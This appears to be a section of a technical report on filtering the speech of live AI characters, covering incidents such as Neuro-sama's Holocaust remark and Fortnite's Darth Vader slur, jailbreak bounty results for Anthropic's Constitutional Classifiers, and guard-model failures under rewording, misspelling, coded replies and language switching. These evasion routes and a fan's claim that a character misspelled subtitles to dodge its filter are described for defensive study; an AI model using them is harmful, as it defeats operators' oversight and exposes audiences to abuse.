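A conventional cascaded system is unlikely to copy a user's voice by accident, because its synthesiser receives text and a fixed voice setting, not the user's speech. GPT-4o processes the user's speech in the same network that generates its own. OpenAI trained it to speak in preset voices created with actors, and added a classifier that checks whether the output matches the chosen voice as the model generates it. If it doesn't match, the system blocks the output.

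| Language of the conversation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice. The samples included other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from its input, and recordings of people. About 4% of the classifier's flags were wrong in English, and about 5% were wrong in other languages.

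An operator can't tell from precision alone how often the filter would interrupt a normal conversation, because precision also depends on what share of the test conversations contained a wrong voice. If half of them did, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0 mean that the classifier stopped about 4% of the normal ones. If only a tenth did, it stopped about 0.5%. OpenAI acknowledged that the system might disconnect more non-English conversations than necessary.

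This kind of filter works well for an AI streamer with a single voice, because the classifier needs to recognise only that voice. It would be a nuisance for a character that does impressions. It might also miss an impression that keeps the approved voice but copies a politician's catchphrases and rhythm, even though listeners would recognise the politician at once.

By 2026, unwanted imitation seems to have become a smaller problem, at least at OpenAI. Red teamers tested GPT-Live for impersonation, scams, childlike voices and other problems. They found that it already followed the rules on voice cloning and impersonation by default, so OpenAI concentrated on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm.

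Those harms are much harder to judge from sound. A classifier can identify a speaker from almost any stretch of a recording, but mockery may depend on one drawn-out vowel and on what someone else said a moment earlier. SentGuard handles only text, and Yu and colleagues leave audio to future work. They note that unsafe content in audio can unfold continuously, without explicit sentence boundaries, and that a guard for speech would need new ways to divide the signal and label the pieces.

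Fixed time windows are the obvious substitute for sentences, but they bring back the problem of unfinished text. A two-second window holds about five words and may cut one off partway. Longer or overlapping windows help, but they add delay or extra checks, as they do with text. A practical design might use the transcript to judge meaning and a separate sound classifier to detect a few narrow properties, such as an unapproved voice, music or shouting.

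### Are models less safe in speech than in text?

OpenAI found only a small difference between GPT-4o's safety test results in text and in speech. It converted its existing text tests into speech, played them to the model and scored transcripts of the answers.

| Measure | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids unsafe answers | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Avoids unnecessary refusals | 0.81 | 0.82 |

As rates, these scores mean unsafe answers rose from about 5% to 7%. Safety training on text had mostly carried over to speech. But the prompts came from a speech synthesiser, so they lacked the background noise and cross-talk of ordinary use, and the scores covered only the words of the answers. OpenAI separately tested a range of voices and accents and found no overall difference in safety behaviour. It did see anecdotal signs that poor sound quality, background noise, echoes and interruptions, which can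 all occur at once in a live show, made the model less safe.

The GPT-Live tests of 2026 are closer to real use. OpenAI took difficult prompts from recordings users had agreed to share, and wrote a second set based on its safety policies and converted it to speech. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the older model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. Higher scores are safer.

| Category | Older model, users' prompts | GPT-Live-1, users' prompts | Older model, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts |
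|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The new model scores much better on most of these measures, though the comparison favours it. OpenAI built the users' set around cases the older models had handled badly, so almost any different model would have had room to improve. For the same reason, the scores don't show how often either model misbehaves in ordinary conversations. OpenAI gives no scores for the same prompts in text, so the results don't show whether speaking makes GPT-Live-1 less safe.

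Emotional reliance is the exception. The score on users' prompts fell from 0.88 to 0.82, although the drop was not statistically significant, while the score on synthetic prompts rose from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI points out that real conversations tend to be longer and more ambiguous, and that some users persist in steering the model towards unsafe answers. A regular viewer's nightly conversations with the same character are more like those conversations than like a single synthetic prompt. A filter that judges one sentence at a time is also poorly suited to detecting dependence that builds up over weeks.

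Both sets of scores measure how the models answer, not how well the live checks catch a bad answer. OpenAI's red teamers tested GPT-Live's safety training with the system-level safeguards switched off, and the system card gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the checks that can interrupt a call. To estimate those rates for a particular character, an operator would need people to listen to recordings of its speech, because a test based only on transcripts would miss the same failures as a filter that reads them.

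## What has got past the filters in front of live audiences?

Four public incidents between December 2022 and September 2026 show how unwanted output can reach a live audience. The operators have said little about how their filters work, so finding out what failed means comparing their statements with what the characters said.

### Neuro-sama's remark about the Holocaust

Neuro-sama first talked to viewers on Twitch on 19 December 2022, with a language model writing its replies and a speech synthesiser reading them aloud. A viewer later asked what it thought about the Holocaust, and it answered, "I'm not sure if I believe it." Morrissy's *AI VTuber Neuro-sama Banned From Twitch After Holocaust Denial Comment* dates the remark to a stream on 28 December. Kotaku's *AI-Controlled VTuber Streams Games On Twitch, Denies Holocaust* (2023) lists other remarks from the same period, including a claim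 that women's rights don't exist.

A filter was probably already running, because Vedal told Kotaku he had been strengthening the filters since the first few streams. A simple filter would have had trouble with this remark because it contains no offensive word, and "Holocaust" appears only in the question. The same seven words would be a harmless answer to a question about ghosts. Stealth Optional, a smaller news site, gives a different version, in which the character asked whether anyone in the chat had heard of the Holocaust and then said it didn't think the Holocaust had happened. A filter that judged each sentence by itself could have passed both of those too.

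Vedal said that the character made controversial remarks because it tried to be witty about whatever people typed in the chat. Besides strengthening the filters, he had begun selecting its training data by hand, and a team of people now moderated the chat and checked everything the character said. He added that it would no longer talk about the Holocaust. Blocking a subject is easier than judging opinions about it, but a complete block would also stop the character from saying that the Holocaust happened.

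Twitch suspended the channel for two weeks on 11 January 2023, about a week after Vedal described those changes. In a message to fans quoted by Kotaku (2023), Vedal said the reason was "something about hateful conduct" and that he would try to appeal and find out more. Twitch did not immediately respond to Kotaku's request for comment.

Twitch's rules forbid denying a genocide, and many people assumed that the Holocaust remark had caused the ban, but the remark was two weeks old by then. Twitch may have acted late on a clip that had gone viral, or it may have acted on something the character said after Vedal had improved the filters. Only the second explanation would mean that the new filters had failed too.

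Neuro-sama's filtering has since become part of the show. Vedal can switch off any of the filters, and when one blocks a reply, the audience gets the word "filtered" instead. Regular viewers know what the word means, and many enjoy watching the character push against its limits. Hu and Freeman classed 18.5% of the comments they analysed as being about this boundary-pushing or about the character's reflections on its own existence.

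About 270 of the 1,891 comments (14.2%) were classed as about the difficulty of moderation. Roughly 113 of these concerned control during a show, and 156 improving the character's behaviour in the long run. One viewer wrote that the filter had worked less well as the character grew more complex, and that Vedal had long ago given up on developing filters. Another suspected the character of misspelling its subtitles on purpose so that a guest couldn't simply read them.

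These are fans' impressions, and Hu and Freeman did not test the filter. A language model can misspell a word without trying to evade the filter. The sample also excluded comments of ten words or fewer and drew more heavily on less popular videos, so the percentages don't show how common each opinion is among viewers.

One of the comments describes a lapse that would be very hard to filter. The viewer recalled Evil Neuro, a second AI character on the same channel, repeatedly telling a guest streamer to mix chicken with "a bunch of drugs". The viewer was uncomfortable because the guest's social media posts suggested that she was struggling with her mental health. A guard model might reasonably classify the line as an absurd joke, and with a different guest it might have been one. To detect the problem the viewer saw, the filter would have needed the guest's posts from the past few months.

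A much stricter filter could drive away some of the show's audience. Ye et al. (2025) surveyed 334 of Neuro-sama's fans and found that its unpredictability first attracted them. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, the character's exchanges with the chat become part of its training data. A viewer who provokes an outrageous answer may therefore make similar answers more likely later, unless Vedal removes the exchange.

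### The moderation tool that "Nothing, Forever" never used

The studio Mismatch Media streamed *Nothing, Forever*, an animated parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, on Twitch around the clock. OpenAI's GPT-3 Davinci model normally generated the text. Each episode included a stand-up routine by the main character, Larry Feinberg. In early February 2023, Feinberg listed ideas for jokes, including calling transgender people mentally ill and blaming them for ruining society, then said that nobody was laughing and that he would stop. According to Gizmodo's *Twitch Kicks AI-Generated Seinfeld Show Off Air After Not-Jerry Makes Transphobic Remark*, Twitch suspended the channel for 14 days.

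The makers first blamed their switch from OpenAI's Davinci model to Curie, a weaker one. They had switched because Davinci started to malfunction that Sunday, which made the show cycle through some of its rooms. Skyler Hartle, one of the two main creators, told fans that the show would not use Curie as a fallback again.

On Monday morning, the team gave a second explanation. They had "mistakenly" believed the show was using OpenAI's content moderation system, but had never put it in place. The show had therefore relied on the model's own behaviour from the start, and switching to Curie only changed the model.

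Davinci might eventually have produced something similar. If it produced offensive lines less often than Curie, that would also have helped to hide the mistake, because a show with few offensive lines sounds the same with or without a filter. Sending the filter a sentence it should block, and checking that it does, would have revealed the problem. The operator can run this test before each broadcast.

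A working filter would have had a good chance of stopping the routine. Three sentences in a row contained offensive claims, totaling 42 words, or about 17 seconds of speech at 150 words a minute. If the program had held each sentence until the filter had checked it, a flag on the first would have kept all three off the air. But none of them contained a slur, and the AutoMod audit showed that a filter that relies on slurs easily misses that kind of material. The makers could also have checked each routine in full before the character performed it, because a sitcom doesn't have to answer its viewers at once.

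The morning after the ban, the show's makers said they were adding OpenAI's moderation tool and would have it running before they returned. They said they were also looking into a second moderation system as a backup. These statements don't establish what was running when the show came back or how well it worked.

The ai_sponge channels, another AI parody, imitated the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. They started in March 2023 and generated dialogue partly from viewers' suggestions, with no restriction on what people could suggest. Sexual dialogue became common, and the channels received several bans. An input filter could have stopped the most obvious sexual requests, though the model might still have produced sexual jokes without them.

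### Darth Vader in Fortnite

Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to Fortnite on 16 May 2025. Players could speak or type to the character. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model generated the replies, and ElevenLabs' technology turned them into speech in a recreation of the voice of James Earl Jones, who had played Vader and died in 2024. His family had given permission.

Epic said Fortnite's AI Darth Vader had three layers of filtering. The character also had written instructions. According to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025), a leaked list included instructions to avoid terrorism and sexual or romantic language, and to "never say or repeat any offensive word".

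A streamer called Loserfruit soon got the character to break the last of those rules, which specifically mentioned repeating offensive words. She put an expletive into a question about food, and the character repeated it before telling her off with, "Such vulgarity does not become you." None of the three layers caught that variant of the word.

PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) gives enough times to reconstruct the morning.

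| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:00 | The character went live |
| By 8:30 | A clip of the expletive was circulating |
| About 9:10 | Another user showed the character saying a homophobic slur |
| 11:19 | Epic announced a fix |

Epic said that it had released the fix within 30 minutes of "this happening in-game" and that it shouldn't happen again. If "this" means the first expletive, which the character must have said before 8:30, the fix was in place by 9:00 at the latest. The clip of the slur appeared about ten minutes after that. The players may have recorded it before the fix, but Epic had aimed the fix at the expletive, so it may not have covered the slur.

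PC Gamer's reporter inferred from Darth Vader's words that the players had asked him for British slang for cigarettes, which includes a word that is also a homophobic slur. A guard model that considers context might allow that word in a conversation about smoking. But Darth Vader never needs to say it, so a word list could have blocked it in every context. It is unclear why Epic's filters didn't block it. The model may have used an unusual spelling, and GamesRadar+ couldn't tell whether somebody had edited the clip.

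Players found other gaps that a longer word list would not close. Loserfruit got the character to discuss romantic partners, a topic its instructions apparently ruled out but most guard models would classify as harmless. PC Gamer mentions evidence that players could trick the character with joke names that sound obscene only when spoken.

Epic could react quickly to the expletive because adding a word to a list takes minutes, while training a filter to recognise puns or flirtation takes much longer. Epic also let parents restrict their children's conversations with Vader, which can prevent a child from hearing what the filter misses.

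### Tilly Norwood's switch to Cantonese

Tilly Norwood is an "AI actress" created by the company Particle6. In September 2026, a version built for interviews appeared on *Piers Morgan Uncensored*, where the actor Tom Conti asked whether the other actors in its forthcoming film were real. The character began to answer in English, then switched to Cantonese mid-sentence. It told Morgan that it had had "a little hiccup", and Bryant (2026), in *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Stuns Piers Morgan After Glitching Mid-Interview*, also treats the switch as a malfunction.

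Alston (2026), in *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Starts Speaking Cantonese Mid-Interview*, reports that the character's creators called the switch to Cantonese intentional. But Eline van der Velden, the founder of Particle6, said only that she was "guessing" that the character wanted to show off its language skills. Neither explanation identifies a technical cause. A language model can produce a plausible excuse for an error without any record of why the error happened.

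A guard model trained to detect harm isn't trained to flag a harmless sentence for being in Cantonese. If a character should speak only English, a language detector would catch the change with little compute. It could also reduce the risk of harmful output getting past the filter, since several guard models perform worse outside English and the operator may not have tested output in the new language.

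AV Club's *Tilly Norwood glitches out on Piers Morgan Uncensored* (2026) describes the interview as a live taping. If the programme aired later, an editor could have cut the glitch, but Morgan shared the clip on social media. A broadcaster who could remove a harmless malfunction may welcome it and leave it in.

### Sorting the failures

The table groups the incidents by cause. Some causes are inferred from what the characters said, because the operators have not published logs of what their filters received and blocked.

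| Failure | Incident | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| No output filter | *Nothing, Forever* | A hate-speech filter, tested before the broadcast |
| Safeguard lost in a switch to a fallback | *Nothing, Forever*, by its makers' first explanation | A filter that checks the output of every model |
| Gap in a word list | Darth Vader's expletive | A list that includes every form of a banned word |
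| Context missed | Neuro-sama's Holocaust remark | A guard model that reads the question and earlier sentences |
| Wrong kind of check | Tilly Norwood's Cantonese | A language detector |

*Nothing, Forever* appears twice because its makers gave two explanations that called for different fixes. If they had acted only on the first, they would have dropped Curie and gone back on the air with Davinci, still without a filter. An operator could also make the opposite mistake and attach a good filter to the main model but forget the backup, leaving the output unfiltered whenever the main model fails. Placing the filter just before the speech synthesiser avoids this, because every model's text passes through it.

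Most of these repairs don't need a better guard model. An operator can use simple tools to test that a filter is on, add the missing forms of a word and detect a change of language. Failures that depend on context are harder to fix. A guard model such as SentGuard, which receives the user's question, has the information it needs to judge Neuro-sama's answer about the Holocaust. But even all the earlier dialogue might not have been enough for a filter to detect that Evil Neuro's joke about drugs was a bad one to make to that particular guest.

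Several layers can also share the same gap, as Epic's three did with a variant that none of them covered. If three filters each missed a tenth of harmful replies, and their errors were independent, only one harmful reply in 1,000 would get past all three. But if all three relied on similar word lists, they would tend to miss the same replies, and the combined miss rate could be close to one in ten. Combining a word list with a guard model and a check on the sound would probably catch more harmful replies than adding two more word lists.

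### What press reports cannot show

Press reports can't show how much a filter blocked. If a character makes one offensive remark in a month, the clip and the headlines will be the same whether the filter stopped four others or 499. Its miss rate would be one in five in the first case and one in 500 in the second.

False alarms are even less visible. When a filter wrongly blocks a joke, the audience never hears it, and few journalists would write about the mistake if they heard about it. An operator who makes the filter stricter after bad publicity may therefore appear to have solved the problem while the show gets steadily duller.

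The lapses that make the news are the ones people can recognise in a few seconds of video, such as Darth Vader swearing. Plausible but dangerous medical advice might pass unnoticed, especially if a voice companion or talking toy gave it in a private conversation that nobody recorded. The amount of coverage is also a poor guide to the number of lapses. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 462* lists five articles about *Nothing, Forever*, and four of their headlines refer to the same short routine.

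Most information about repairs comes from the operators. Epic measured its 30 minutes from when the swearing happened in the game, but outsiders don't know exactly when that was. Vedal, who had built Neuro-sama's filter, gave the assurance that the character would no longer discuss the Holocaust. Twitch banned the channel days later.

Neuro-sama's filter, however, replaces each blocked reply with the word "filtered", so a researcher could estimate how often it acts by counting the word in a few hundred hours of recordings. The count would include some occasions when the character used the word as a joke, and leave out any periods when Vedal had switched the filters off. The researcher would still need Vedal's logs to find out how many of the blocked replies were harmful.

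## How well do guard models hold up against people trying to beat them?

A fixed test set that uses each question once doesn't show how well a guard model holds up against an audience that can keep trying. Viewers of an AI streamer hear at once whether an attempt worked, can copy each other's attempts from the chat, and can share a successful one on a forum before the next show. Even a guard that catches 99% of a test set can miss an attempt during a show, and one harmful reply is enough to cause a scandal.

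### How small miss rates add up

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of getting a harmful reply past both the model's own training and the filter. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model produces a harmful reply to one attempt in 100 and the filter misses one in ten of those, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. Over 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. To reduce that to 1%, the operator would need to lower the chance per attempt to about one in 500,000.

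| Attempts | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39.4% | 4.9% |
| 5,000 | Almost 100% | 99.3% | 39.3% |

How long 5,000 attempts take depends on the product. An AI streamer that gives 240 replies an hour would need about 21 hours, or seven three-hour shows, to answer that many, even if every message were an attack. In a game where thousands of players each talk to their own character, it could take minutes.

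Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance can be lower or higher than the formula gives. It is lower when many people try the same thing, because if the filter reliably blocks an idea, the thousandth viewer to try it adds almost no risk. Suppose that in nine shows out of ten the viewers never find a weak spot, and in the tenth every attempt has a 1% chance of causing a lapse. The average is 0.1% per attempt, but with 5,000 attempts per show, the chance of a lapse in a given show is only about 10%, and the tenth show would have about 50 lapses.

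The true chance is higher when attackers learn from earlier attempts. Someone who hears which ones nearly worked can improve the next one, so p rises during the show. Once an attempt succeeds, others can repeat it until the operator fixes the problem.

Some attempts are also much more dangerous than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, so the chance of at least one success becomes

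1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

One study found that a few queries often account for much of the risk, and that the highest probability of a harmful response to any query in a batch grows predictably with the size of the batch. The researchers used 900 queries to forecast that probability for 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Many queries that usually fail still work occasionally, so an operator who tries each attack only once in rehearsal could overlook a weakness. The forecasts assume that attackers don't adapt, so they underestimate the risk from a live audience.

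### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic ran the most thorough public test of a guard under attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two guards for the Claude models, one for the input and one for the output. Both learn from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what is permitted and what is forbidden. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

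A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category in the constitution. Software then translates them, rewords them, or puts them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks, and the researchers add a lot of harmless text to limit false alarms. They can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples instead of collecting and labelling them by hand.

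The output classifier is a language model with an extra layer that scores the response after every token. If the score passes a threshold, the program stops the stream. During training, every prefix carries the label of the complete response, y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless:

L = λ·L_next + the sum over all prefixes of L_BCE(y, p_t)

Here p_t is the predicted probability of harm after token t, and L_BCE penalises it for being far from y. L_next is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, which helps keep the classifier from fitting its training data too closely. The score for a prefix should settle near the share of responses that begin that way and turn out to be harmful. This is much like StreamGuard's forecast, but it doesn't require sampling several continuations of each prefix.

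In use, the program can't take back a decision to stop. To reflect this, training gradually replaces each token's score, p_t, with the highest score so far. If three tokens score 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the third counts as 0.7. One stray high score in a harmless response therefore adds a penalty at every later token. This teaches the classifier to give a high score only when it is confident. The replacement is gradual because using the highest score from the start can make training unstable.

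### The paid test and the automated one

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part over two months. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. It told participants how the system worked and usually let them resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

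Testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to beat Anthropic's prototype, by the company's estimate. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no tester got more than six, even across all of that tester's reports. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would be far too much for a real product.

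One apparent universal jailbreak came from a fault in the program around the classifier, which could send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier raised a flag. A talking character would take nearly 40 seconds to speak that many tokens, so operators need to test both the guard and the mechanism that stops the output.

Sharma and colleagues then replayed a sample of the red teamers' prompts with different safeguards in place.

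| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The unguarded rate is low, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers. Even so, the classifiers made much more difference than the safety training.

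For the automated test, the researchers built a more practical version with rules about chemical weapons. Against 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased the computing needed by 23.7%. In 117 of the attempts (1.17%), harmful information went out before the output classifier stopped the response.

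### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a guarded version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Four participants got answers to all eight questions, each in the last two days. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

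The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer contained enough detail, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them as people found weaknesses. A live audience doesn't need a grader, because viewers can hear whether a character has said something outrageous.

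These results are encouraging for the danger Anthropic had in mind, because making a weapon takes many steps, and a filter that spoils some of the answers can prevent most of the harm. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified 50-step process. With an unguarded model, each step has a 95% chance of success, so the whole process succeeds 7.7% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). With the classifiers, and assuming an attacker as good as the best red teamer, each step has a 77% chance, so the whole process succeeds about twice in a million tries.

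A live show differs because a single success is enough to do damage. In the public challenge, 339 people got past the first question, though it may have been an easy one. In the paid test, at least four reports succeeded on each of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. Had those questions been offensive remarks, an audience would have heard all ten.

The classifiers also had a narrower target than a show's filter would. A useful answer about chemical weapons usually contains a lot of technical detail, which gives a classifier plenty to recognise. Neuro-sama's remark about the Holocaust was seven words long and made sense only alongside the question it answered. Anthropic says the method can work for any topic, but neither test measured how well it resists people trying to make an AI say something offensive.

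### Small changes in wording

Rewording a response can change a guard model's verdict even when the meaning stays the same. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reports that one guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

The study used a language model to reword a set of responses, discarded versions that changed the meaning, and counted how often at least one rewording reversed the guard's verdict. The table covers responses on which each guard was confident before the rewording. Granite Guardian is IBM's guard model and ShieldGemma is Google's.

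| Guard | Reversed after a confident "unsafe" | Reversed after a confident "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50% | 0.25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8B) | 60% | 0.06% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 39% | 0.58% |

Rewording caused many more misses than false alarms. The percentages are round numbers (50 and 60), so the "unsafe" group probably contained few responses, and the exact figures may not be reliable.

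Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give every version of a response the same score. Using the average score as the target made the guards more likely to call everything safe, so the researchers set a lower target whenever a few versions scored as much safer than the rest. Averaged over confident and uncertain verdicts, the reversal rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7% for Llama Guard 3 and from 27.9% to 9.1% for Granite Guardian. Accuracy on the BeaverTails benchmark rose by about two points for both.

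The training helped less with unusual styles. On responses rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, a legal document, a melodrama or a pirate, Granite Guardian reversed 18.9% of its confident "safe" verdicts before training and 26.9% after. A character that talks like a pirate may set off far more false alarms than a benchmark of ordinary assistant replies would suggest.

Filters that look for particular words are especially sensitive to spelling. Shukla and colleagues took 50 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o make small changes to their spelling, spacing or punctuation. Twitch's AutoMod caught all the original phrases, but only 4% of them after some of the changes. It still caught almost every version of a few notorious slurs, so Twitch may have prepared for those.

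### Unfamiliar requests

Guards may also do well on public benchmarks because their training data included similar material. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a request as business or research. The table gives overall accuracy for five of the guards.

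| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. The public set included about 500 harmless prompts and the new set only ten, which lowers the score of a guard that lets nearly everything through. If each guard treated harmless prompts the same way in both sets, Llama Guard 3 was weak on both, catching roughly 22% of the harmful prompts in the public set and 19% in the new one. Under the same assumption, Qwen3Guard's rate fell from about 91% to 30%, a decline that the mix of prompts doesn't explain.

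The labels may explain some of that decline. One of the new prompts asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information. Young treats it as something a guard should block, but many people would call it an ordinary question. The test covers only single prompts in English, so it doesn't measure how well the guards judge a character's replies.

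Two guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6% of cases and the smaller Granite Guardian in 11.1%. LiveKit's example filter could treat such an answer as approval. A safer program would block the text unless the guard returned a clear approval.

### Long conversations and other languages

An audience can also lead a character towards a subject gradually. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tests guards on whole conversations and measures their AUROC, the probability that a guard gives a randomly chosen harmful conversation a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. On conversations written by people, the paper reports 0.695 for the one-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 0.997 for the smallest Qwen3Guard. The Qwen3Guard model is the smaller of the two, so size doesn't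 explain the difference.

A model can still produce harmful responses under emotional pressure, even with a guard in place. *HRGuard* (2026) tests manipulation in relationships over conversations of up to five turns. The small model Llama 3.2 3B complied harmfully in 23.2% of cases even though Llama Guard was checking the exchange. This rate reflects the model's behaviour as well as the guard's, but it is high for a companion character that talks with the same person every night.

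Switching languages is another simple way to give a guard unfamiliar input, since guards, especially older and smaller ones, do worse outside English. *BabelSafe* (2026), which compares 11 multilingual guards, highlights low false-alarm rates only for guards that catch at least half of the harmful material. It needs this threshold because a guard that can't process a language, and so flags nothing, would also raise no false alarms.

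### Why no weaker filter can catch everything

Better training could reduce many of these failures, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter much weaker than the model it guards can't catch every harmful prompt. Their proof depends on a cryptographic device called a time-lock puzzle.

A time-lock puzzle hides a message so that the sender can lock it quickly but nobody can open it without a long calculation. The best-known version requires the solver to compute

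r^(2^t) mod n

This means squaring the number r over and over, t times, and keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two large primes. The sender knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and using more computers doesn't help.

The proof starts from the many arbitrary wording choices in ordinary prompts, which a program can imitate with random numbers. An attacker replaces those numbers with a harmful instruction locked inside a puzzle. The locked puzzle looks just as random, so the resulting prompt reads like an ordinary one. Ball and colleagues construct a model that recovers the numbers from the wording, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. If the filter could still distinguish these prompts from ordinary ones, it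 could also distinguish a locked puzzle from random numbers, which the proof's assumptions rule out.

The paper proves a similar result for output filters, even those that run for longer than the model. The result applies only where harm is very hard to recognise from the text, such as in a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. The paper notes that if harmful output is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build.

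*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions in a later version. Time-lock puzzles must exist, and so must one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The input filter must be significantly faster than the model and have no access to the model's internals. Harmless prompts must also vary enough to hide a message.

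The cryptographic assumptions are widely used but unproven. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break the repeated-squaring puzzle, so the 2025 version points to newer puzzles based on a mathematical problem called Learning With Errors, which may resist quantum computers. The argument would hold as long as at least one suitable puzzle remained secure.

The assumption about speed fits most live systems, since their guards have to be small and fast. It would no longer hold if an operator used a guard as powerful as the generating model, but that would add cost and delay. The theorem also doesn't cover guards that read the generating model's internal signals, as PGuard does.

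The theorem proves that a weaker filter can't protect some models, but not how often filters will fail in practice. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but reply that artificial-looking weaknesses have become real problems before. In 2016, for example, a thief used a flaw that had seemed theoretical to steal over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. That is a good reason not to promise perfect filtering, but everyday filters are still worth using, because a viewer who coaxes a character into swearing isn't using a time-lock puzzle, and the filter can check for the swear word directly.

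### How defenders can respond

An operator can lower the risk without improving the guard by allowing fewer attempts. In the formula, cutting the number of attempts tenfold helps about as much as cutting p tenfold. With p at 0.1%, going from 5,000 attempts to 500 reduces the chance of a lapse from 99.3% to 39.4%. An AI streamer can't answer every message anyway, so the operator can limit how often it answers any one viewer.

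Bans limit how many times an attacker can try. Suppose the operator bans anyone whose messages lead to three flags. An attacker who triggers the filter half the time would last about six attempts. A viewer who asks 20 innocent questions, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being banned. But people can come back under another name. Shukla and colleagues created 30 developer accounts to finish their audit because Twitch repeatedly banned their chatbots.

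Fast updates limit how long a shared trick works. Anthropic suggests investigating users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and updating the classifiers if those users have found a weakness. Sharing can also help the operator, who can find tricks that people post publicly. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* says that since May 2025 the company has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats found on social media and other public forums. An update may block only the reported version, so the operator should test close variants before calling the problem fixed.

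Checking the input and output together can catch attacks that would get past either check alone. If a user persuades the model to answer in a private code, the output may look harmless to a guard that hasn't seen the request. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up such a code. The successor to their system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), needs less compute and uses "exchange" classifiers, which judge the output together with the input.

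Operators can also reveal less to attackers about what the filter blocks. When Neuro-sama says "filtered", everyone watching learns that the filter blocked the last attempt. If the character changed the subject in its own voice instead, viewers would find it harder to tell whether the filter had blocked a reply or the model had changed the subject on its own, though regular viewers would lose a running joke.

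## What does filtering after generation cost compared with training the model to behave?

A filter uses computing power on every reply, including harmless ones, and often delays the reply. In-model alignment is done before the show and adds no computation or delay during it, but it can change everything the character says and requires access to the model's training. A third approach is to read the generating model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes each token.

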